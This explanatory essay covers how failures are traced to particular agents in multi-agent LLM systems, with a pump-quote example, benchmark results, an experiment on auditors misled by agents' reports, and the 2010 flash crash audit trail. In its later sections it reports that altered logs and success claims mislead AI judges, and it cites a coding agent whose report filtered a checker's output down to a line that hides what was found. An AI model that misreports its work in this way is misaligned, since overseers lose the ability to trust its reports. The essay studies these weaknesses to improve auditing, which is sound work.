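Suppose a planner agent and a searcher agent prepare a quote for a customer who wants 12 pumps. The current price is €450 per pump, and this customer gets a 10% discount.

| Step | Agent | What it does | Would correcting this step save the quote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the price of the pump | Nothing obvious to correct |
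| 2 | Searcher | Opens last year's list and answers "€400, from prices_2025" | Yes |
| 3 | Planner | Asks for the discount but misspells the customer's name | No, the searcher finds the customer anyway |
| 4 | Searcher | Answers "10%" | Nothing to correct |
| 5 | Planner | Calculates 12 × €400 × 0.9 = €4,320 | Yes, if it notices the year in the file name |
| 6 | Planner | Sends a quote for €4,320 | Yes, if it sends the right figure, €4,860 |

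The error becomes visible at step 6, when the customer receives a quote that is €540 too low. Steps 2, 5 and 6 all pass the test, and step 2 is the decisive one because it comes first. The last step of a failed run nearly always passes, since the agent could have given the right answer there. The choice of decisive step therefore depends heavily on the rule that the earliest passing step counts, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts as a benchmark convention.

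Under a different rule, the fault can lie with a different agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If the planner was instructed to check the date of every price, the quote could still have been corrected after step 2, so the decisive step is the planner's at step 5. Both rules are reasonable, but they would give a developer two different answers about which agent to fix.

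### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and called the collection Who&When. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, labelling the agent and step at fault. The researchers then gave the same job to OpenAI's GPT-4o, showing it the log in three different ways.

The simplest method is to show a model the whole log and ask which agent made the mistake and at which step. Another is to have the model go through the log one step at a time and stop at the first step it considers a mistake. This second method can pick the wrong step if an early mistake was harmless, such as a misspelt name.

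The third way is to search by halves. The model chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then splits that half and chooses again, until one step remains. A log of 90 messages takes at most seven choices. But if each choice had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all seven would be right only 48% of the time. In the pump example, a model that chose steps 4 to 6 because of the wrong total could never get back to step 2.

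Reading the whole log at once gave the best average score for naming the right agent (53.5%), while going step by step gave the best average score for naming the right step (14.2%). On the shorter logs, the model that read everything at once named the right step less often than random guessing would have (about 13% compared with 19%). On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never named the right step.

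The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many logs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. A developer could act on that finding even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

### What the agents had in front of them

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not all the input they received. In the pump example, such a log might show the planner's calculation but not whether the planner had received the file name. If the system had shortened the searcher's answer to "€400" before passing it on, the planner could not have noticed the year. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

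They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's full input, instructions and tool results. They compared GPT-4o's accuracy with and without this extra information, giving it tools for looking up individual steps.

| | Outputs only | Full trace | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 54% | 66% | 22% |
| Right step | 17% | 30% | 76% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 76%" is a relative gain. Accuracy at finding the decisive step rose from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points, so even with the full trace the model picked the wrong step about seven times in ten. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

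A company may keep only ordinary monitoring data, not full traces. This data shows which components ran and whether they reported an error. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether it is enough to find the step that went wrong. They generated 312 artificial runs and planted a fault in 216 of them. In a typical faulty run, an agent picks a valid reference to the wrong customer order, and nothing looks wrong at that point. Another component then looks up the reference, a tool successfully updates the wrong order, and a final check reports a mismatch.

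Zhu and Pu gave five models versions of these runs with different amounts of detail. One version kept only general fields from OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. With it, the models detected almost every failure but found the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they named the update to the wrong order, which was only the symptom. Zhu and Pu chose these fields conservatively, so a company that records more could find the original fault more often.

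With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the origin in 97.2% of the faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. When Zhu and Pu removed the record of what each agent had chosen, no model found any origins. When they instead removed tool inputs and state changes, four of the five models did as well as before or better. A shorter record can therefore be more useful than a longer one if it includes the agents' decisions. For the pump quote, the name of the file the searcher chose matters more than a copy of its contents.

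The same five models did much worse on real failures, finding the decisive step in TraceElephant's runs only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time. Each planted fault had one known cause and followed a similar pattern, whereas people had to judge what caused the real failures. Zhu and Pu also cut each request in these runs to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

### Current accuracy

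*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports how newer models do on Who&When logs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
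| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

This is a big improvement on 2025, when none of the three reading methods with GPT-4o found the step that went wrong in more than 9% of long logs. The differences between the new models mean less. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by only one log in the last column.

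Specialised methods can help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that filters out irrelevant parts of the log, then identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time. The same filter raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. Logs with one agent are much easier, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its tests because existing methods already get nearly all of them right.

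Some of this accuracy may come from guessing where mistakes usually happen. In TraceElephant, Magentic-One's decisive steps are mostly near the start, so a program that always named an early step would sometimes be right without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much better a method does than a guess based on position alone. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell how much of a score comes from interpreting the log.

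### Running the task again with one step changed

Someone who suspects a step can also test it. Chen and colleagues did this with an automated procedure:

1. A model reads the trace and proposes up to three suspect steps. For each, it says what went wrong and what the step should have produced.
2. The system runs the task again up to the suspect step.
3. A program changes the input to that step to steer the agent away from the mistake.
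4. The model checks whether the next three steps go as expected or the old fault comes back.

For the pump quote, the program might add "use the 2026 list" to the searcher's instructions at step 2. If the searcher then answers "€450" and the planner calculates with that figure, step 2 remains the most likely source of the error.

Replaying raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. It also doesn't test whether the whole task would have succeeded, as the definition requires, because Chen and colleagues stop after three steps. They do this because many corrected runs still fail later for other reasons. Replaying also requires a safe copy of the agents' environment, so that they don't, for example, send a real customer a second quote.

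People can do the same by hand. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a developer go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents carry on from there. The 14 people who tried it mostly made instructions more detailed, simplified tasks or changed the agents' plan. They still found it hard to tell whether an edit had made any difference.

### A marker of authorship in the text

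Sometimes there is no log, because someone pasted the agents' text into an email, for example. An auditor may also have only the reports of agents from several companies, with no shared log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, which hides a marker of authorship in the agents' choice of words.

A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one. Under this scheme each agent has its own secret key, which slightly raises some scores and lowers others. The pattern changes with the preceding tokens, so an agent doesn't keep favouring the same words. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, the marker made no significant difference to accuracy.

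The auditor has a register of all the keys. For each stretch of text, the auditor's program calculates how well the tokens fit each agent's pattern, and it marks a handover where the best match changes. In a simplified example, a key favours half of the possible tokens at each point, and the agent picks a favoured one 60% of the time instead of 50%. A passage of 200 tokens would then contain about 120 favoured ones. A passage of the same length by another author would contain at least that many only about three times in a thousand. In a passage of 20 tokens, the expected counts are 12 for the agent and 10 for another author, a difference too small to be more than very weak evidence.

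With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs. The usual methods then identified the agent at fault at most 4% of the time. When they used the markers to restore the names, accuracy rose to between 22% and 24%, still below the 33% to 54% for intact logs.

The scheme works only if every agent uses its key, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the marker. Nian and colleagues don't address deliberate forgery. The agent that wrote a passage also may not be the one that made the mistake. The planner wrote the pump quote, so the marker would point to the planner even though the searcher opened the wrong list.

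### When experts disagree about the cause

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, which the experts weren't always sure of. The three who labelled Who&When were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured the experts' initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. In both projects, the experts then discussed the difficult cases until they agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

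Experts could disagree about which step went wrong in the pump quote. At step 1, the planner asked for "the price" without saying which year. One expert might find this clear enough, since a quote needs current prices. Another might call it the first mistake, which would make step 1 the decisive one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such labels costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a way to learn attribution without them.

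Some failures also have more than one cause. Suppose the searcher had also got the discount wrong. If only the price is corrected and the run continues, the quote is still wrong, so the price mistake isn't decisive. But it is decisive under Zhang and colleagues' wording, which has the later actions adjusted "to ensure correctness". *ASCon* (2026) avoids having to choose by allowing several agents to be at fault, each with its own list of steps and kinds of fault. This suits a developer who wants to repair everything, but someone dividing the blame would still need to decide how much each mistake mattered.

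A log may also lack the information needed to identify the cause. Zhu and Pu made pairs of runs in which the fault began in different places but the models saw the same record, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the record was detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. An instruction to rule out other origins first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. It also increased the share of cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer when the evidence was sufficient, from 24% to 34%. A principal who gets a confident verdict should therefore ask which evidence in the log rules out other origins.

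Finally, failure attribution can only identify steps that are in the log. At PocketOS, the decisive step was probably the agent's request to delete the volume, but no agent had made the token so powerful or the deletion immediate. In the pump example, somebody had left last year's price list where the searcher could find it.

### Looking inside the models

Naming step 2 doesn't explain why the searcher opened the old list. The list might have been the first file in the folder, or its name might have matched the request better. Interpretability research could in principle help, but work on failure attribution has so far mostly studied the model that reads the log instead of the agent that made the mistake.

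Zheng and colleagues gave Who&When logs to seven small open models and trained linear probes, like the one Aghzal and colleagues used on a web agent, to pick out the faulty step. On short logs, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right step 14% of the time with the best prompt, while a probe of the same model found it 48% of the time. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They then tried to close the gap with a method called *grafting*. Attention heads are the parts of the network that draw information from earlier text. The researchers found one group of heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and another that most influenced the model's written answer. They then pushed the second group towards whichever step most of the first group focused on. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on short logs to 30%.

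That is a real improvement, but it doesn't prove that the model "knew" the answer. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled logs, and they could have learned where in a log the labelled step usually is. Most people who investigate a failure can't use grafting on the strongest models, because it requires access to the network's internals. For now they would do better to ask GPT-5.6 Terra, which found 52% of the steps in short logs without that access.

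*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) uses a simpler signal that requires only probabilities. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an action before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The score is proportional to log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>). If training reduced the probability of an action from 8% to 2%, the logarithm is log(0.25) ≈ −1.4, which suggests that the action was a poor one. On Who&When, this score needed no labelled logs and came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for the task.

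The two versions can be of a different model from the one that acted. Many of the Who&When agents ran on GPT-4o, but Oh and colleagues scored the logs with open models. A low score therefore means that a trained model would have been less likely to take that step, but it doesn't explain why the original agent took it.

To look for that reason inside the searcher's model, researchers would need access to the model and its exact input at step 2. Even then, they might correct the error without fully explaining it, as Aghzal and colleagues did. For the pump quote, it would be easier to rename the old price list or add the year to the request, then run the task several more times. If the searcher opened the right list whenever the request included the year, the manager would have a usable explanation and would know to include the year next time.

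## Six companies' agents and an auditor who reads their reports

When several companies' agents work on the same job, an investigator may have only the agents' reports to go on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that each company logs only its own agents, and that nobody can combine the logs unless the companies have built a shared system to do so.

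*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested whether a language model can use such reports to find where a fault began. When the agents suspected the wrong step, the model nearly always repeated their mistake, though it could find the right step more than half the time from the original documents.

### A supply chain with a planted defect

In the simulation, an order went through raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, intake at a distributor and intake at a shop. One agent handled each step. The steps belonged to one, three or six companies, depending on the run. Each company's agents ran on a separate server with a limited set of tools, so they couldn't look up how the whole chain was organised.

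Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing required document. The sixth step never had a defect, because no later agent could have noticed it. Each of the 480 cases also had a copy without the defect, which showed how often the agents raised false alarms.

Suppose the order is for steel brackets and the inspection record from step 3 is missing. The freight agent at step 4 might file this report (the wording is invented, but the format is Arslan's):

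```
ESCALATED. Anomaly type: omission. Suspected origin: step 1.
Report: The file contains no dimensional inspection record.
```

The observation is correct, but the suspicion is wrong. The other agents never saw this report, because the program that ran the chain passed them only the order's documents. An agent's wrong suspicion could therefore mislead the auditor but not the next agent.

Arslan tested three different numbers of companies, each with four versions of the agents' instructions, for 12 set-ups. Each set-up ran six agents on 480 cases and a clean twin of each case, with five repetitions, for a total of 345,600 requests across all 12. He ran all of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and again with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The main auditor was a different model, Qwen3-30B.

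### Shared responsibility

Before collecting the data, Arslan publicly registered a hypothesis about *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. He expected agents to give fewer useful warnings if their instructions made flagging problems a shared responsibility instead of each agent's own. He also expected this difference to grow with the number of companies.

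Arslan measured how well the agents distinguished defective runs from clean ones by subtracting the share of clean runs with a warning from the share of defective runs with one. This difference grew by an estimated 0.9 percentage points for GPT and shrank by an estimated 1.8 points for Claude, but both estimates are compatible with no change.

Warnings were slightly worse when responsibility was shared, by 3.8 points for GPT and 5.9 for Claude, regardless of the number of companies. But this was not the registered test, and for GPT the effect was clear with only one of three wordings.

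Diffusion of responsibility can be much stronger when agents divide up a task themselves. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), single agents and teams of nine built a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. Team members tended to keep to their own modules and were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the coordinator write down the safety requirements. Arslan's agents all had a standing duty to report problems, which may be why sharing responsibility made less difference.

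### What the auditor found

Arslan then divided the defective runs by whether any agent had named the true origin. For example, if every warning about the brackets wrongly blamed step 1, the run would count as one where no agent had named it. The table shows how often the auditor found the true origin.

| Agents | Had any agent named the true origin? | Auditor read the reports | Auditor read the original documents |
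|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 69.4% |

An accuracy of 4.1% is much worse than guessing at random among the five possible steps, which would be right 20% of the time. Blaming the same step in all of these runs could have scored 31%. The auditor did so badly because in about 95% of all runs it chose a step that some agent had suggested, and in these runs all the suggestions were wrong.

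No agent named the true origin in 59.5% of the runs with GPT's agents, compared with 27% of the runs with Claude's. When a document was missing, GPT's agents blamed step 1 in 95% of their accusations, almost regardless of which document it was.

With six companies, GPT's agents were right 6.1% of the time when the defect came from their own company and 37.2% when it came from another. This gap isn't good evidence that the agents were protecting their own companies, because their accuracy depended on the defect's position in much the same way when one company owned all six steps and there was no other company to blame.

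Arslan also gave the auditor runs with no defect, with a prompt that said there might or might not be one. In the 7,996 runs where no agent raised an alarm, the auditor never accused anyone. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of GPT's runs and 62.6% of Claude's. Claude's agents raised false alarms in only 281 runs, but the auditor named somebody more often in those runs than when there was a real defect (40.4%). An auditor that mainly passes on alarms may also miss a real defect that none of the agents noticed.

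The wording of the auditor's prompt also affected its answers. In an earlier trial, the prompt wrongly stated that somebody had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this claim in 62.3% of GPT's clean, silent runs and 83.3% of Claude's. A manager who asks which supplier caused a problem, without first checking whether any of them did, may therefore get a name even if none was responsible.

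### Deleting the suspected origin

The reports differ from the original documents in many ways, so comparing the two can't show why the auditor failed. Arslan therefore deleted one clause from each report, such as "Suspected origin: step 1" in the bracket example. The auditor still saw the alarm, the type of problem and the agent's description of it.

| Agents | Agents' suggestions | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change (points) |
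|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

"Right" means that at least one agent had named the true origin. The clause clearly contributed to the auditor's failure, since nothing else had changed. But even without it, the auditor did worse than with the original documents (for GPT's agents, 45.2% compared with 60.3%), so the reports probably also lacked some useful evidence.

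The gain also varied with the defect's step. When GPT's agents were wrong about a defect at step 5, deleting the clause raised the auditor's accuracy from 0.8% to 73.5%. For a defect at step 2, accuracy rose only from 1.3% to 8.8%.

Arslan checked two other explanations for the gains. He had collected the two sets of answers two days apart, and the auditor model could have changed in between, so he repeated the test with both kinds of report mixed. The gains were almost the same. The agents' descriptions might also have revealed the true origin. When he left out the runs in which they did, the gain for GPT's agents stayed at 41.2 points and the gain for Claude's fell to 20.1.

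### When hiding the suspicions helps

Whether a company should hide the agents' suspicions from an auditor depends on how often they are wrong. Let *p* be the share of runs in which no agent names the true origin. For GPT's agents, the average change in the auditor's accuracy, in percentage points, is

41.2 × *p* − 14.7 × (1 − *p*).

This is zero when *p* = 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2), or about 26%. Hiding a wrong suggestion raises the auditor's accuracy nearly three times as much as hiding a right one lowers it, so hiding them all helps if they are wrong in more than about one run in four. GPT's agents were wrong far more often than that. Claude's agents were wrong in 27% of runs, close to their break-even point of about 25%, so the auditor's overall accuracy on their runs barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

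A company could estimate *p* from past cases with known causes, but the estimate might no longer hold after a supplier changes its model. Arslan also suggests putting observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the auditor could work without the conclusions while other people could still read them.

### Stronger auditors and a software supply chain

Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditors, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. He also simulated a software supply chain in which six vendors handled the source code, build, tests, code analysis, security scan and release. The table covers only runs in which the agents' suggestions were wrong.

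| Test | Agents | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software supply chain | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

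Wrong suggestions misled every auditor, though those from Claude's agents misled Claude Sonnet 5 less than they misled the others. A stronger model was not always a better auditor. Without the clause, GPT-5 found the origin in 28.1% of runs with GPT's agents, compared with 45.2% for the much smaller Qwen model in the main test.

The loss from hiding correct suggestions varied more. With GPT's agents, the two stronger auditors lost 30.0 and 17.5 points, which puts the break-even point above 26%. With Claude's agents, they lost only 4.5 and 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. In the software chain there was no clear loss, so a company there would have had little reason to show the auditor the suspicions. A company would therefore have to measure its own gains and losses rather than treat the 26% as a general rule.

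### How far to trust the experiment

The companies were simulated and had no money or reputation to protect. The agents ran on small models. The results apply only to agents that raise alarms, and three of the seven other inexpensive models Arslan screened raised none in 300 attempts. Arslan is the paper's only author, and only one person checked a sample of the cases. That person found the defects real, but thought that in half of the missing-document cases it was debatable whether the document mattered.

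The central comparison is exploratory. Arslan had planned to compare an auditor with limited information to one with full information. The limited auditor was supposed to read the messages between agents, but his agents sent none, so he used their reports instead. He came up with the one-clause test and the division into right and wrong suggestions later. The tests with stronger auditors and the software chain are more convincing in this respect, because he settled their plans before collecting the data.

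### Agents that adopt one another's errors

In many real systems, agents do read each other's messages, so an error can spread before an auditor gets involved. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions and the evidence needed to answer them, with or without another agent's answer. On questions a model could answer correctly by itself, it switched to a wrong answer 11% of the time after seeing the other agent's answer, and 32% of the time in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 switches the researchers examined, the model had copied the other agent's specific mistake.

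Simple precautions didn't help much. The model still adopted errors when it was instructed to put the evidence first, when the message was labeled "unverified tool output", and when it had to give its own answer before seeing the message. Removing every message isn't a solution either, because it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points when the other agent was right, much as deleting correct suspicions did in Arslan's test.

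Agreement between agents is also hard to interpret. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), groups of five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions. On questions where they disagreed, 37% of the answers changed when the agents had to reconsider without seeing each other's answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% changed to another agent's answer once the agents saw what the others had chosen. Those switches corrected 349 mistakes, introduced 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases. A principal who sees five agents agree can't tell from that whether they checked each other's work or copied it.

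Hard tasks may make this worse, since *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models follow the group most on the tasks they find hardest. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each agent amplifies, weakens or corrects the errors it receives, and uses this to predict how errors affect the final answer. This method could help a developer decide where in a chain of agents to put a check.

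### Evidence that doesn't come from the agents

Arslan's experiment shows why an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the conclusions it is checking. Accountants have long had similar rules. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US standard for company audits, evidence is generally more reliable if the auditor obtained it directly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Asking a company's staff does not provide enough evidence by itself.

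Human auditors can also be swayed by other people's conclusions. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, found that auditors who knew how serious management considered a weakness in the company's financial controls were unintentionally influenced by that view. The influence was smaller when the auditors had to write down how likely the weakness was to affect the accounts and how large the effect could be. An auditor model could similarly list the evidence for each step before naming one, though Gong and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough if the model can also see the agents' suspicions.

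A report can still leave out observations after its conclusions are deleted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check code for likely mistakes, but filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms". That line doesn't show whether the check found anything. The auditor in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long tasks, therefore inspects the files and programs the agent has changed and treats the agent's report as an unverified summary.

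Access to the source document can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the worst judge with the document scored 0.775 for accuracy, while the best judge without it scored 0.587.

But giving an auditor more records can make it less accurate. In *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026), models judged whether generated videos showed what the user had asked for. If the request was for a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it, a failed clip might show her only holding the mug. Three openly available models accepted 7% to 19% of the failed clips when they saw only the video, and 78% to 90% when they also saw a log that reported success. The log hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. These models could see the video, whereas the strong auditors in Arslan's test had little evidence apart from the reports.

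Xu proposes showing a judge only the evidence that can settle the question. For example, the judge would see the video when assessing what happens in it, and the log when checking whether the agent made a plan first. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) likewise found that two judges, one reading the agent's record and one inspecting what the agent had changed, caught more harm than a single judge given both kinds of evidence.

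The agent's log is not fully independent evidence either, because the software that runs the agent usually writes it. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models read such logs and identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. The researchers then altered one entry in each of 115 logs. Two of the models detected about half of the alterations. The third detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs.

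Dai and colleagues also kept a second record, outside the agent's software, of everything that passed between that software and the model. By comparing the two records, they detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 84 untouched logs. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, had left some of the model's actions out of its own logs in 19 of 28 runs, though no one had tampered with the logs.

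A signed log can still be wrong, because the signature shows only that the company stands by it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a signed log that passes every check and lists three outgoing emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor still can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

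In the bracket example, the inspection company's measuring machine might keep its own log. If the log shows that nobody measured the brackets, the fault began at step 3, regardless of which step the agents suspected. If the log shows a measurement, the investigator would next ask the inspection company for its copy of the record and check whether the company ever sent it on.

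## The 2010 stock market crash and the audit trail that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and at first nobody in charge could explain it. The fall briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to a Reuters story on NBC5. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling in this "flash crash". Unlike language-model agents, they followed rules that people had written, and nobody could ask them for an explanation. But they belonged to many firms and reacted to each other faster than a person could follow, and each firm and exchange kept its own records.

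### From 2:32 to 3:08

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. Their staffs published a joint explanation of the crash on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of it. The official explanation begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because the seller gains if the index falls.

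At 2:32 pm New York time, a fund company, which Reuters soon identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

The weakness of the 9% rule is that heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many buyers. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though nobody else wanted to own them.

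High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, did pass contracts back and forth in this way. The table combines the official account with details from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sale begins |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
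| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of that morning's level, and trading stops for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
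| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fall spread to the stock market when arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden fall so that people could check what was happening, but this also took buyers out of the market. Orders can then go through at stub quotes, placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*), and some shares sold for a cent.

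An automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market, triggered the five-second stop. Traders could still submit orders during the stop, which gave buyers time to return.

All of this could have happened without any program malfunctioning. Anyone who knew the 9% rule could have predicted how Waddell & Reed's program would respond to a given volume of trading. But it was hard to work out how the many programs like it had affected one another.

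### Why the explanation took 147 days

Investigators found the large seller quickly because every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could identify the accounts on both sides. The E-mini records that Kirilenko and colleagues used give those accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. Each record also has a sequence number, so researchers can order trades made within the same second.

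Shares traded on many exchanges and off them, with no such common record. Twelve days after the crash, the two regulators published 151 pages of early findings with six working hypotheses, which Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called "not very illuminating". By then the SEC had examined data on more than 19 billion traded shares and on the best prices for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) called reconstructing a few hours of such trading "an enormous undertaking".

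There was a lot of data, and it was hard to combine. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that investigators who merge records from different sources first have to translate them into one format. They can then link two records only if both contain some of the same details, such as an order number. Otherwise they have to match the records by hand, or can't match them at all. Regulators could also request data from brokers through the electronic blue sheets system, but in 2010 its standard format didn't include the time of a trade.

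In June 2010, the SEC worked with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to introduce trial "circuit breakers", which pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast. Regulators could take this precaution before they fully understood the crash because a pause can help regardless of why the price is moving.

### Disagreement with the records in hand

CME rejected the idea that Waddell & Reed's sale had caused the crash. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of those traded during the sale. The official figures also cast doubt on the idea, because they show that the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 after the worst of the fall, mostly while the price was recovering.

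The sale could still have caused the crash. Its share of the volume is a poor measure of the pressure it put on prices, because so much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Over those 15 seconds, high-frequency traders took part in trades of 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only 200 more.

People even disagreed about how the program had sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately at a price already on offer. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. The difference matters because a seller who waits for buyers usually pushes the price down less than one who takes whatever they offer. Kirilenko and colleagues mention both studies in a footnote.

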